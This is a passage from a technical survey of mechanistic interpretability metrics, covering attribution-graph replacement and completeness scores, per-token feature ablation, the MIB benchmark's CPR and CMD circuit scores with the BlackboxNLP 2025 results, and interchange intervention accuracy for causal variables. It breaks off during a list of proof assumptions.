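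To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues added back the part of each MLP output that the features missed, as an "error node", a fixed correction that nobody has interpreted. They also froze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from every other, at their values from the original run. The corrected model matches the original's output exactly even if the features are poor, so its loss recovered would always be 100%. The researchers therefore measured how much of the influence on the output comes through features and how much comes from error nodes.

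They first take the absolute strength of every connection and rescale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its connections. They then calculate two scores:

- The replacement score is the total strength of all paths that run from the input tokens to the output, so influence that starts at an error node does not count.
- The completeness score looks at each node's direct inputs and averages the share that does not come from error nodes, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

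An example shows how the replacement and completeness scores differ. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets half of its input from the tokens and half from another error node. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced back to the tokens, which is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The completeness score is a weighted average of the non-error share of each node's input. That share is 80% for the output, which has a weight of 1, and 50% for the feature, which has a weight of 0.8, so the score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8, or 67%.

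The completeness score gives partial credit for each explained step, while the replacement score counts a chain of steps only if every step is explained. On one example prompt, cross-layer transcoders scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, and transcoders trained separately for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. Reporting only completeness would make the two methods look nearly equal.

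The graphs are too large to read in full, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them and count the removed nodes as errors. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, and one with 27 nodes had a completeness of 0.58. The default pruning threshold keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, but completeness at that setting was 0.70 because some of the influence comes from error nodes. The 80% therefore does not measure the fraction explained. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses the same threshold to cut a graph of a 14-turn conversation from 7,239 nodes to about 1,300.

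The most important gap in both scores is that neither counts attention patterns as unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it omits why the model attended to that word, which is that it also followed "Aunt". They say such graphs miss the interesting part of the computation, yet freezing the attention patterns lowers neither score. Wang and colleagues' 87% has the opposite gap, because they tested their attention heads with every MLP block intact.

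The names of the scores are also used with other meanings. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), both scores on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, count only the features that a user has sorted into groups. A feature left out of every group lowers the score even if the transcoder captured it well. Several different percentages can also be reported for a single transcoder. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents software for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a variance explained of about 0.7 to 0.8, a replacement score of 0.8 and a completeness of 0.95 on two small models.

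### Measuring one feature at a time

Loss recovered averages over all the tokens in a text, but researchers usually measure one feature's importance at a single token. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) shows that the choice of token can matter more than the choice of SAE.

In this kind of test, the experimenter subtracts the feature's contribution from the activation at one token and measures the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. By convention, the token is the one where the feature is most active. That token depends on the SAE, so the experimenter may test nearly the same feature from two SAEs at different tokens.

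Noël first checked this on six SAEs that Google released for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. He matched similar features between them and found that each pair agreed on the token for only 30% to 48% of the matched features. Even among near-identical features, the highest agreement was 60.2%.

He then trained six SAEs to measure how much this affects the results. All six started from the same random values, so each feature was initially identical across them, and all were trained on the same 12 million tokens. They differed in one training choice, such as the learning rate, the number of active features or the order of the data. Noël repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B, and measured each feature both on each SAE's preferred tokens and on tokens shared by all six.

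| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Features with the same top token in two SAEs | 13.9% | 11.3% |
| Variance from SAEs disagreeing about a feature, at their own tokens | 7.6% | 11.9% |
| The same variance, at shared tokens | 0.0% | 2.4% |

Most of the apparent disagreement between SAEs therefore came from measuring them in different places. Enlarging the test set from 96 to 1,536 sequences reduced agreement on the top token in Gemma-2-2B from 18.1% to 10.0%, because there were more tokens to choose from. In an earlier analysis of the same model, differences between tokens for the same feature in the same SAE made up 67.4% of the variance.

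There is strong evidence that SAEs select different tokens, since this holds for SAEs that Google trained at full scale. The evidence that shared tokens solve the problem is weaker, because it comes from small SAEs and two models of one family, and covers only the features that were active at a common token in all six SAEs. A different rule for choosing shared tokens gave 6.3% instead of 2.4% for Gemma-3-1B, so the improvement there depends partly on the rule.

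Noël recommends that papers reporting the effect of ablating a feature do four things:

1. **State the position and the number of positions.** With only one token per feature, a reader cannot tell a stable effect from an accident of which token the SAE picked.
2. **Report the effect per unit of perturbation.** Removing a strongly active feature changes the activation more. Noël compared the rarest features of a trained SAE with similar ones from an untrained SAE. On raw KL divergence, the trained features had 0.68 times the effect of the untrained ones. After dividing by the size of the change, they had 1.69 times the effect.
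3. **Exclude special tokens from pooled statistics.** Models usually place a marker at the start of the text, and its activation can be so large that it dominates any average. Including it moved the variance explained of one of Google's SAEs from 0.863 to −3.5. By the formula above, the squared error was then 4.5 times the variance.
4. **Give the range across training choices.** Noël compared SAEs with freely trained decoders against ones whose decoders he held close to their random starting values. The advantage of free training ranged from 1.007 to 2.297 times across eight comparisons, so any single comparison could have suggested no benefit or a large one.

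The third item also applies to variance explained for a whole SAE, where an unstated choice about a single token can make a good score meaningless. The first item applies only to tests of individual features, and Noël does not extend it to methods that swap features between inputs and count how often the answer changes.

Noël also examined five published papers that ablate single features. Four did not state the token position in the sections he reviewed, and the fifth used one hand-picked token per case. None reported dividing the effect by the size of the perturbation. Some may have used these controls without describing them. Noël acknowledges that an earlier draft of his paper also left out the position because it had not seemed like a choice.

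## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark: scoring circuits

Noël's recommendations let researchers choose their settings as long as they state them, whereas a benchmark fixes most of the settings in advance. Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 so that researchers could run different circuit-finding methods on the same prompts and score them with the same formula. Later that year BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, held a competition using MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and results.

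MIB is meant to let readers compare two scores without checking how each team computed them. This mostly works for scores on MIB's own leaderboard, but much less well for scores in papers that borrow its metrics.

### What the benchmark fixes

A circuit-finding method usually gives every edge or component an importance score, and a circuit of a given size consists of the highest-scoring edges or components. Researchers supply their own scores to MIB, which standardizes nearly every later step.

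| Choice | MIB's setting |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Indirect object identification (IOI); adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits; multiple-choice questions (MCQA) about the colours of objects; school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), in an easy and a hard set |
| Models | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
| Combinations | Only those where the model gets at least 75% of the task right |
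| Ablation | Resample, from one fixed counterfactual input per prompt |
| Metric | Logit difference between the prompt's correct answer and the counterfactual input's correct answer |
| 0% reference | The model with every component ablated |
| Circuit size | A weighted share of the model's edges |
| Control | Random circuits |

Each task has separate prompts for finding circuits, tuning the method and testing it. There are two test sets, one public and one private. Researchers upload their circuits, and the organisers score them on the private set. For IOI, the private set has 1,000 prompts with names and objects that appear in neither the training set nor the public test set, so a circuit can't score well merely by suiting particular names. The sets vary a lot in size. Addition has 34,400 training prompts, while the colour questions have 110, with only 50 in the private test set.

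MIB's 0% reference differs from the one behind Wang and colleagues' 87%. It is the model's output when every activation comes from the counterfactual input, so the model gives the counterfactual answer. If the two prompts are mirror images, with logit differences of 4 and −4, a circuit that has no preference between the answers has a faithfulness of (0 + 4) / 8, or 50%, but would get 0% on Wang and colleagues' scale. An MIB faithfulness of 50% may therefore mean that the circuit can't do the task at all.

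Fixing the size of a circuit takes some care as well, since some methods pick edges, others pick whole components and others pick single dimensions of a component's output. MIB converts all of these to edges:

|C| = Σ (share of *u*'s output dimensions that are in the circuit), summed over every edge (*u*, *v*) in the circuit

The benchmark then divides the result by the number of edges in the model. Suppose a head in GPT-2 small has 100 outgoing edges and an output of 768 dimensions. Including the whole head adds 100 to the count. Including only 192 of its dimensions adds 25, because each edge then counts as a quarter. When a method selects whole components, all of their outgoing edges count, whether or not they are useful. An early head adds more to the count than a late one because it feeds more of the model.

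### Two scores for two aims

Faithfulness at one circuit size says little about another size, and a team that may choose its own size can choose a flattering one. MIB therefore tests each method at ten sizes. Nine are circuits with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the edges. The tenth is the full model, whose faithfulness is 1 by definition. Plotting faithfulness against size gives a curve, and two scores summarise it:

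CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Here *k* is the circuit's share of the edges, from 0 to 1. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is perfect.

The two scores exist because researchers look for circuits with different aims. For those who want only the parts that make a model good at a task, CPR rewards a circuit for leaving out the Negative Name Mover Heads. Researchers who want to know how GPT-2 actually completes the sentence have to include those heads, and CMD penalises a circuit for doing either better or worse than the model. According to BlackboxNLP's call for entries, *Shared Task* (2025), earlier evaluations often implicitly conflated the two aims.

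In practice, the area has to be estimated from a handful of points. A small invented example has four:

| Circuit size | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The trapezoidal rule multiplies the width of each interval by the average of the values at its two ends.

CPR = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.99

CMD = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.19

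The CPR of 0.99 is close to a perfect match with the model only because errors cancel. Small circuits fall short of the model and large ones overshoot it. CMD includes both errors, and slightly overstates their total here because the straight line from 0.8 to 1.2 passes through 1. The true area between the drawn curve and 1 is 0.15.

### Half of the edges, 40% of the score

The ten sizes are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, but the integral runs over a linear one. The wide gaps between the large circuits therefore dominate the result. Under the trapezoidal rule, the points have these weights:

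| Circuit size | Weight on a linear scale | Weight on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% (four circuits) | 1.4% | 38% |
| 2% and 5% | 6% | 23% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 12% |
| 50% | 40% | 12% |
| 100% (the full model) | 25% | 5% |

The full model carries a quarter of the weight in MIB scores and always scores 1, so circuits that explain nothing at any of the nine sizes get a CMD of 0.75 rather than 1, and a CPR of 0.25 rather than 0. Random circuits have a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75 in the eleven combinations of model and task that Arad and colleagues list, which is close to the value for explaining nothing. A CMD of 0.7 therefore does not mean "30% explained".

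Small circuits also have little effect on CMD and CPR, even though circuits are meant to be small. Suppose one method's circuits explain nothing below 1% of the edges and are 90% faithful from there on, while another's explain nothing below 10% of the edges and are perfectly faithful from there on. The second method scores better on both metrics, with a CMD of 0.07 against 0.08 and a CPR of 0.93 against 0.92. But most interpretability researchers would surely prefer the first, which captures nearly the whole behaviour with a tenth as many edges.

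A high CPR implies more overshoot than it seems to. The highest CPR in Arad and colleagues' results is 3.20, for IOI in Gemma-2. The full model contributes only 0.25 of that, so the nine smaller circuits must have an average faithfulness of about 3.9, weighted by size, which means they recover on average nearly four times the effect they are supposed to explain.

### Which methods score well

Measuring each edge's effect by ablating it takes one model run per edge, so most of the methods that MIB compares estimate the effect instead. Edge attribution patching (EAP) takes the difference between an edge's activations on the original and counterfactual prompts and multiplies it by the gradient, which is the rate at which the metric changes with that activation. This extrapolates in a straight line from a single point, so it is wrong where the true relationship is curved. EAP with integrated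 gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. One version takes these steps in the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) and another in the activations.

Each method also needs a replacement value for its estimates. This value can differ from the one MIB uses in the test, and the table shows the effect when it does. All the CMD scores come from tests with resample ablation on the private prompts. The last column is for InterpBench, a transformer whose correct circuit is known in advance.

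| Method and the replacement it searched with | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Llama | CMD: MCQA, Qwen | CMD: ARC (hard), Llama | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| EAP, mean | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| EAP, optimal | 0.30 | not reported | 0.11 | not reported | 0.77 |
| EAP, resample | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, resample | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
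| EAP-IG on activations, resample | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

EAP gets 0.29 on IOI in GPT-2 when it searches with averages and 0.03 when it searches with resampling, the ablation used in the test. The difference is about a third of the distance between explaining nothing and a perfect score. A search has an advantage when it uses the same ablation as the test, as with ACDC on the compiled model, so this difference alone doesn't show that resampling finds better circuits. The advantage is much smaller elsewhere (0.20 with averages and 0.18 with resampling on the hard science questions). On CPR it sometimes reverses, as for IOI in Qwen-2.5, where EAP gets 0.71 with averages and 0.26 with resampling.

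InterpBench offers a partial check, because its score, AUROC, involves no ablation at test time. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge of the correct circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. EAP does slightly better with averages (0.78) than with resampling (0.73), the opposite of its CMD results. This suggests that at least part of the gap in CMD comes from using the same ablation as the test. The evidence is only suggestive, because InterpBench is a single model and the random ranking scored 0.06 away from chance, more than the 0.05 between the two versions of EAP.

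EAP-IG on inputs has a nearly perfect CMD on IOI in two ordinary models, but it ranks about three in ten pairs of edges in the wrong order on the model with a known circuit.

### A CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03

In Arad and colleagues' tables, EAP-IG on inputs has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 for IOI in GPT-2. A reader could easily take this to describe a series of circuits that greatly outperforms the model while matching it almost exactly. No such series is possible. CMD adds up every deviation from 1 as a positive number, whereas in CPR the deviations above and below 1 cancel. It follows that

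CMD ≥ |CPR − 1|

for any one series of circuits. A CPR of 1.85 requires a CMD of at least 0.85.

The two numbers must therefore describe different circuits found by the same method, probably because edges can be ranked with or without the sign of their importance scores. Ranking by signed score puts helpful edges first and harmful ones last, which produces overshoot and a high CPR. Ranking by absolute value includes strong edges of both kinds, which keeps the circuit close to the model and CMD low. Both rankings are sensible for their respective aims, but anyone using "the circuit that EAP-IG finds" has to decide which one they mean, and the scores of one circuit don't apply to the other.

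This applies to the competition's entries too. The leading entry on CPR has a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 for IOI in GPT-2. A single series of circuits with that CPR would have a CMD of at least 1.43.

### The BlackboxNLP competition

Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. Their parallel version averages each edge's scores from EAP and the two kinds of EAP-IG. Their sequential version starts edge pruning, a slower and more precise method that learns which edges to keep, from EAP-IG scores. A hybrid averages the scores from all four methods.

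Another team kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how it selected edges. It noticed that an edge can score positively on some prompts and negatively on others, so it recalculated the scores on resampled training data and dropped the edges whose sign was unstable. It also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest with those whose scores were largest in absolute value. It treated building the circuit as an optimisation problem instead of simply taking the top edges. The third team scored whole paths from the input to the output.

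Arad and colleagues report notable gains. For each of the nine combinations that at least one team entered, the table compares the best entry on each metric with the best existing method.

| Task and model | CMD, best existing | CMD, best entry | CPR, best existing | CPR, best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 2.43 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.63 | 1.88 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 3.20 | 3.01 |
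| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.08 | 2.39 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.71 | 1.70 |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 1.87 | 1.22 |
| ARC (easy), Gemma-2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.70 | 1.63 |

On CMD, the entries improved on existing methods in three of the nine cases, each time by 0.01. The tables have no error bars, and one of the three improvements was measured on 50 test prompts, so it is hard to tell whether any of them is real. Existing methods also already scored between 0.01 and 0.03 on IOI, which left very little room to improve. The entries did better on CPR, getting the best score in five cases, with some sizeable margins on IOI. But a higher CPR at this level means still more overshoot, and whether that counts as progress depends on the aim.

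The two metrics can also rank the same method very differently. On the colour questions in Llama-3.1, a method that scores whole components rather than edges has the best CPR (1.87), but its CMD of 0.33 is more than three times that of the best edge method. Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner and that the best method seems to depend on the metric.

The call for entries let teams submit for a subset of the models and tasks. The edge-selection team covered nine of the eleven combinations, and the other two teams covered three each. Nobody entered either set of science questions for Llama-3.1, the largest model. The hybrid looks strongest on CPR partly because it ran only on GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5, the two smallest models. Averaging each team's own entries would therefore compare scores from different combinations of models and tasks. Arad and colleagues suggest that limits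 on memory, running time or access to hardware may explain the gaps. They did not measure how much computing each method needs, so a method that needs a hundred times as much as EAP gets no penalty.

The leaderboard stayed open after the competition. Its rules allowed two submissions a week, which weakens the private test set a little. Entrants can't see the prompts, but between the call in May and the deadline in August, a team could have compared about twenty variants using their private scores and kept the best.

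### The metrics in 2026

Three papers from 2026 use MIB's vocabulary in three different ways.

Arora and colleagues come closest to the original. Their paper is about circuits of single neurons, and they used MIB to check RelP, their method of scoring importance, which replaces the nonlinear parts of the model with linear approximations when it calculates gradients. They kept MIB's ablation and its hyperparameters, ran RelP on Llama-3.1 with three random seeds and reported CMD only:

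| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | MCQA | ARC (easy) | ARC (hard) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, resample | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, resample | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Because the benchmark is shared, Arora and colleagues could copy the older methods' scores from Mueller and colleagues' paper, and anyone can check their conclusion against the numbers. They write that the benchmark confirms RelP as the best-performing attribution method, but in the table its average score only ties with that of plain EAP. RelP has the best score on three tasks, but other methods match it on two of them. Arora and colleagues also reported the best of several variants of RelP, and they do not say in their appendix whether they used the public or the private test set.

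The MIB run scores attention heads and whole MLP blocks, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge, so a CMD of 0.08 doesn't measure how faithful their neuron circuits are. Those circuits have their own faithfulness scores, measured with mean ablation. The appendix describes the resample ablation on MIB as identical to the procedure in the main experiments, but the main text specifies mean ablation, so the two sets of percentages come from different tests.

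Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation*, use what they call a variant of CPR. They looked for circuits in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that affect how useful a training example is, for instance how easily the model learns it. Since such a mechanism may push the output in either direction, they took absolute values:

Abs-CPR = |T(circuit) − T(corrupted)| / |T(full) − T(corrupted)|

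*T* is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one, and the corrupted run has random noise added to the input embeddings. Because the score uses absolute values, a circuit can score well by moving *T* in the wrong direction. Suppose *T* is 4 for the full model and 1 for the corrupted run. A circuit with a *T* of −2 favours a wrong answer, and its ordinary faithfulness is (−2 − 1) / (4 − 1), or −100%. Its Abs-CPR is +100%, the same as for a circuit that reproduces the model perfectly.

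Lee and colleagues also plot a separate Abs-CPR value for each number of edges instead of computing an area. This makes Abs-CPR a version of faithfulness, the quantity that CPR integrates. Separate values are useful here because the circuit they went on to use has 250 edges, or 0.3% of the network, and MIB's integral would have given circuits that small almost no weight. They compared each circuit with random edges at every size, and the discovered circuits scored substantially higher. The result is therefore informative, but it can't be compared with a CPR from the leaderboard.

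In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) make the most direct criticism of the two metrics. They object that CPR rewards overshoot, and that both metrics weight the range from 1% to 2% of the components the same as the range from 50% to 51%, where almost any ranking has already recovered the behaviour. They show two faithfulness curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, one that rises early and one that rises late and then overshoots. CPR and CMD both favour the late curve. The paper's alternative, the circuit recognition score (CRS), favours the early curve because it measures the area on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, circuits with 5% of the edges or fewer hold over 60% of the weight instead of 7%, as the right-hand column of the weights table above shows.

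With a logarithmic scale, the score also depends on the chosen starting point. Extending the scale down to 0.01% would give even more weight to tiny circuits.

In their main experiments, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also changed what the curve measures. Their circuits consist of attention heads only, and the 0% reference is the model with all of its heads ablated and its MLP blocks still running. For a direct comparison on MIB they used the public test set, where one untuned run of their method had a better CMD than the circuits released with a rival method. So the names CPR and CMD now cover at least the following:

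| | MIB leaderboard | RelP | CRS paper, main experiments | Abs-CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Edges, or units converted to edges | Heads and MLP blocks, or edges between them | Attention heads | Edges |
| Replacement | Counterfactual input | Counterfactual input | Counterfactual input | Noise in the embeddings |
| Metric | Logit difference | Logit difference | Logit difference | Log-probability margin |
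| 0% reference | Everything ablated | Everything ablated | All heads ablated | Corrupted run |
| Summary | Area, linear scale | Area, linear scale | Area, linear and logarithmic | One value per size |
| Test prompts | MIB, private | MIB, set not stated | The team's own | SciQ, a set of science questions |

The metric's name therefore identifies only the general idea of the calculation. For a leaderboard score, the prompts, ablation, logit difference, reference and circuit sizes are also fixed, but the reader still needs to know how the edges were ranked.

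### What a good score leaves open

MIB tests each circuit with one ablation and one counterfactual input per prompt. This makes the methods comparable, but readers can't tell from a CMD of 0.03 how the circuit would perform under another ablation. The IOI circuit's percentage changed substantially when Miller and colleagues changed the ablation. Readers also can't tell from the score whether a different circuit of the same size would have done as well.

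Both metrics also measure only whether a circuit is sufficient, meaning that it can do the task when the rest of the model is ablated. To measure whether the circuit is necessary, Vaidyanathan and colleagues add a metric called kill, which ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model intact. Kill is 1 if this does as much damage as ablating all the candidate components, and 0 if it does none.

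The two questions can have different answers because backup components can take over when others are ablated. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated GPT-2's Name Mover Heads as a group on IOI, the effect was 0.14, against 0.74 for the Backup Name Mover Heads. When they held downstream components at their normal values, so that the backups could not take over, the effects were 1.16 for the Name Movers and 0.60 for the backups, reversing the order. EAP and EAP-IG estimate the effect of one edge at a time, and backups distort this kind of measurement.

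A circuit can also be necessary for uninteresting reasons, because some components support nearly everything a model does. To detect this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablate the same circuit while the model does other tasks, and subtract the average damage:

net = min(1, kill on the target task) − average over the other tasks of max(0, kill)

The cap at 1 stops a circuit from raising its score by doing more damage when removed than the ablation of every candidate does. CPR has a similar overshoot problem, but for circuits that are kept. The floor at 0 stops an improvement on one task from hiding damage to another. If a circuit's kill is 1.3 on IOI, 0.2 on addition and −0.1 on subject-verb agreement, its net score is 1 − (0.2 + 0) / 2, or 0.9. A circuit made of general-purpose components might also have a kill of 1.3 on IOI but 0.8 on each of the other tasks, for a net score of 0.2. MIB's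 two circuit metrics would give these circuits the same scores if both reproduced the model's logit difference on IOI equally well.

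## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark: scoring causal variables

MIB's second track scores the claim that some part of a model's activations plays the role of a named variable, such as the carried 1 in a sum. A circuit score covers only which parts of a model a task needs, not what those parts represent. The second track uses causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) generalised this theory.

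### Taking the carry from another sum

The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a causal model, a small program whose intermediate values have names. For two-digit addition, the program adds the ones digits, sets a carry to 1 if they come to more than 9, and adds the carry to the tens digits. On 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. Mueller and colleagues test whether a language model stores this carry in a particular place:

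1. They run the program on 17 + 25 but take the carry from 30 + 47, where it is 0. The program now outputs 32.
2. They run the language model on 30 + 47 and record its activation at one layer and token. An invertible function, here called a feature map, converts the activation into features, some of which supposedly hold the carry.
3. They run the model on 17 + 25, overwrite those features with the recorded values, convert back and let the later layers continue.
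4. If the model outputs 32, the pair counts as a success.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs that succeed:

IIA = (number of pairs where the program and the model give the same output after the swap) / (number of pairs)

*PLOT* (2026), which presents a method for locating such variables, defines IIA in the same way but lets each task decide what counts as the same output. A reader also needs to know five other things:

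| What to state | In the carry test |
|---|---|
| Causal model | The program above |
| Counterfactual set | Half random sums, half sums chosen to change the carry and little else |
| Layer and token | Every layer, at the last token of the prompt or of the second number |
| Class of feature map | For example, a rotation with 16 features for the carry |
| Filter | Drop a pair if the model gets either prompt wrong |

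The carry shows how much the counterfactual set matters. One of the benchmark's pairs replaces the carry in 17 + 75 with the carry from 11 + 71. The program predicts 82, which is also the answer to 11 + 71, so a swap that copies the whole answer, or just its tens digit, passes without swapping the carry. With 30 + 47 as the source, copying the tens digit would give 72 and copying the whole answer would give 77, so only swapping the carry would give 82.

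In Llama-3.1, Mueller and colleagues found that the carry variable seemed to appear in the middle layers when they used sums that changed only the carry. With random sums, they report failing completely to find it, and they conclude that the first result probably reflected the tens digit of the answer.

IIA also has no fixed 0% reference. A swap that does nothing scores about 50% on the random sums, because the carry stays the same about half the time. It scores 0% on the carry-only pairs, the other half of the set, where the answer must always change, so it averages about 25%. A swap that copies the whole answer averages about 50% if the carry-only pairs all resemble 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. An IIA of 50% on this task is therefore no evidence that the model computes a carry.

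### Rotations, neurons and SAE features

The benchmark compares several ways of choosing features. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a rotation of the activation space so that swapping a few of the rotated directions has the effect the causal model predicts. The other methods learn a mask that selects from existing features: neurons (here, single dimensions of the residual stream), principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or features from publicly released SAEs. The simplest baseline swaps the whole vector.

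Two of the variables below come from multiple-choice questions, where the hypothesis is that the model finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base prompt labels its options A to D and the counterfactual prompt labels them W to Z, with the first option correct. Swapping the position should produce A, and swapping the answer should produce W. The country variable comes from RAVEL, a set of questions about cities, where a successful swap changes a city's country but not its continent or language. Each cell gives the average IIA over layers, in percent, with the best layer in brackets.

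| Features | ARC (easy), answer, Gemma-2 | ARC (easy), position, Gemma-2 | RAVEL, country, Llama-3.1 | Carry, Llama-3.1 | Carry, Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 (94) | 76 (88) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) | 31 (35) |
| Masked neurons | 82 (99) | 63 (80) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) | 33 (43) |
| Masked principal components | 78 (98) | 64 (81) | 48 (54) | 37 (56) | 32 (44) |
| Masked SAE features | 70 (89) | 54 (70) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) | 32 (44) |
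| Whole vector | 63 (100) | 43 (74) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) | 29 (35) |

DAS has the best layer average almost everywhere. As Mueller and colleagues acknowledge, this isn't surprising, because DAS is the only method that uses the causal model to build its features. The main failure is on the carry variable, where Gemma-2 is at chance and Llama-3.1 shows only faint signs of success, possibly because it reads a multi-digit number as a single token.

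Averaged across layers, SAE features scored 1 to 14 points lower than neurons in all 16 combinations of model and variable on which the benchmark tested both. On the best layer, SAE features scored higher in three of the 16, each time by 1 point. One disadvantage for SAEs is that the benchmark adds their reconstruction error back from the base prompt, so any information about the variable that the SAE failed to capture keeps its old value during the swap. The comparison also covers only variables that researchers had already named, whereas people often use SAEs to look for concepts that nobody has specified.

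The name-completion task has a different metric. Wang and colleagues' S-Inhibition Heads carry two signals about the repeated name, its position and its identity, and the causal model predicts the logit difference from them:

logit difference = 0.048 + 2.005 × position signal + 0.768 × identity signal

Each signal is normally 1 and becomes −1 after a swap that inverts it, so the predictions range from 2.82 to −2.73. The score is the mean squared error. DAS scores 2.20 for position and 2.08 for identity, a typical error of about 1.5 logits. Swapping whole heads scores 2.45 for position and 2.82 for identity.

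### Average layer or best layer

For the answer variable on ARC (easy) in Gemma-2, DAS scores higher than masked neurons on the layer average (88 to 82) but lower on the best layer (94 to 99). The whole vector ranks last on the layer average and first on the best layer, where it has a perfect score.

That perfect score is guaranteed, because the vector at the last token of the last layer determines the model's output, so copying all of it copies the answer. A mask over neurons can come close to copying the whole vector by selecting nearly every neuron. Mueller and colleagues limited DAS to half of the dimensions for this variable, which probably explains why it scores lower. The score at the best layer is therefore weak evidence of whether a method has isolated the answer from everything else.

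The layer average has a different flaw, because it penalises a method for not finding a variable in layers where the model may not represent it. In Gemma-2, DAS isolates the position of the correct option mainly in the middle layers, first at the token of the correct letter and then at the last token. A method that found the position perfectly, but only in those layers and at those tokens, would get a mediocre average. Scores for every layer and token, which Mueller and colleagues plot for some variables, avoid both problems.

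### Non-linear maps in the competition

Mueller and colleagues suggested that the carry might be stored non-linearly, in which case no rotation could isolate it, and hoped that richer feature maps would do better. One team tried this in the BlackboxNLP competition with two extensions of DAS. The first, called orthogonal, passes the features through a tanh function, which squashes them into the range from −1 to 1. The second, called non-linear, adds a small MLP. Arad and colleagues report these layer averages:

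| Variable and model | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, continent, Llama-3.1 | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| RAVEL, country, Llama-3.1 | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| RAVEL, language, Llama-3.1 | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| MCQA, answer, Qwen-2.5 | 86 | 90 | 89 |
| MCQA, position, Qwen-2.5 | 78 | 78 | 81 |
| MCQA, position, Llama-3.1 | 77 | not submitted | 81 |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 54 | 53 | not submitted |

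The simpler method accounts for nearly all of the large gains on RAVEL. Neither method improved the score for the carry variable, and the team did not submit the more flexible one for it. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible map may itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls. However, they say that the MLP is active only during training, so the map they scored may be less flexible than its name suggests.

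### Any algorithm in any network

The warning comes from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, who prove that, without limits on the feature map, essentially any network implements any algorithm for its task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
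- For every possible output, each layer has some activation that produces it.
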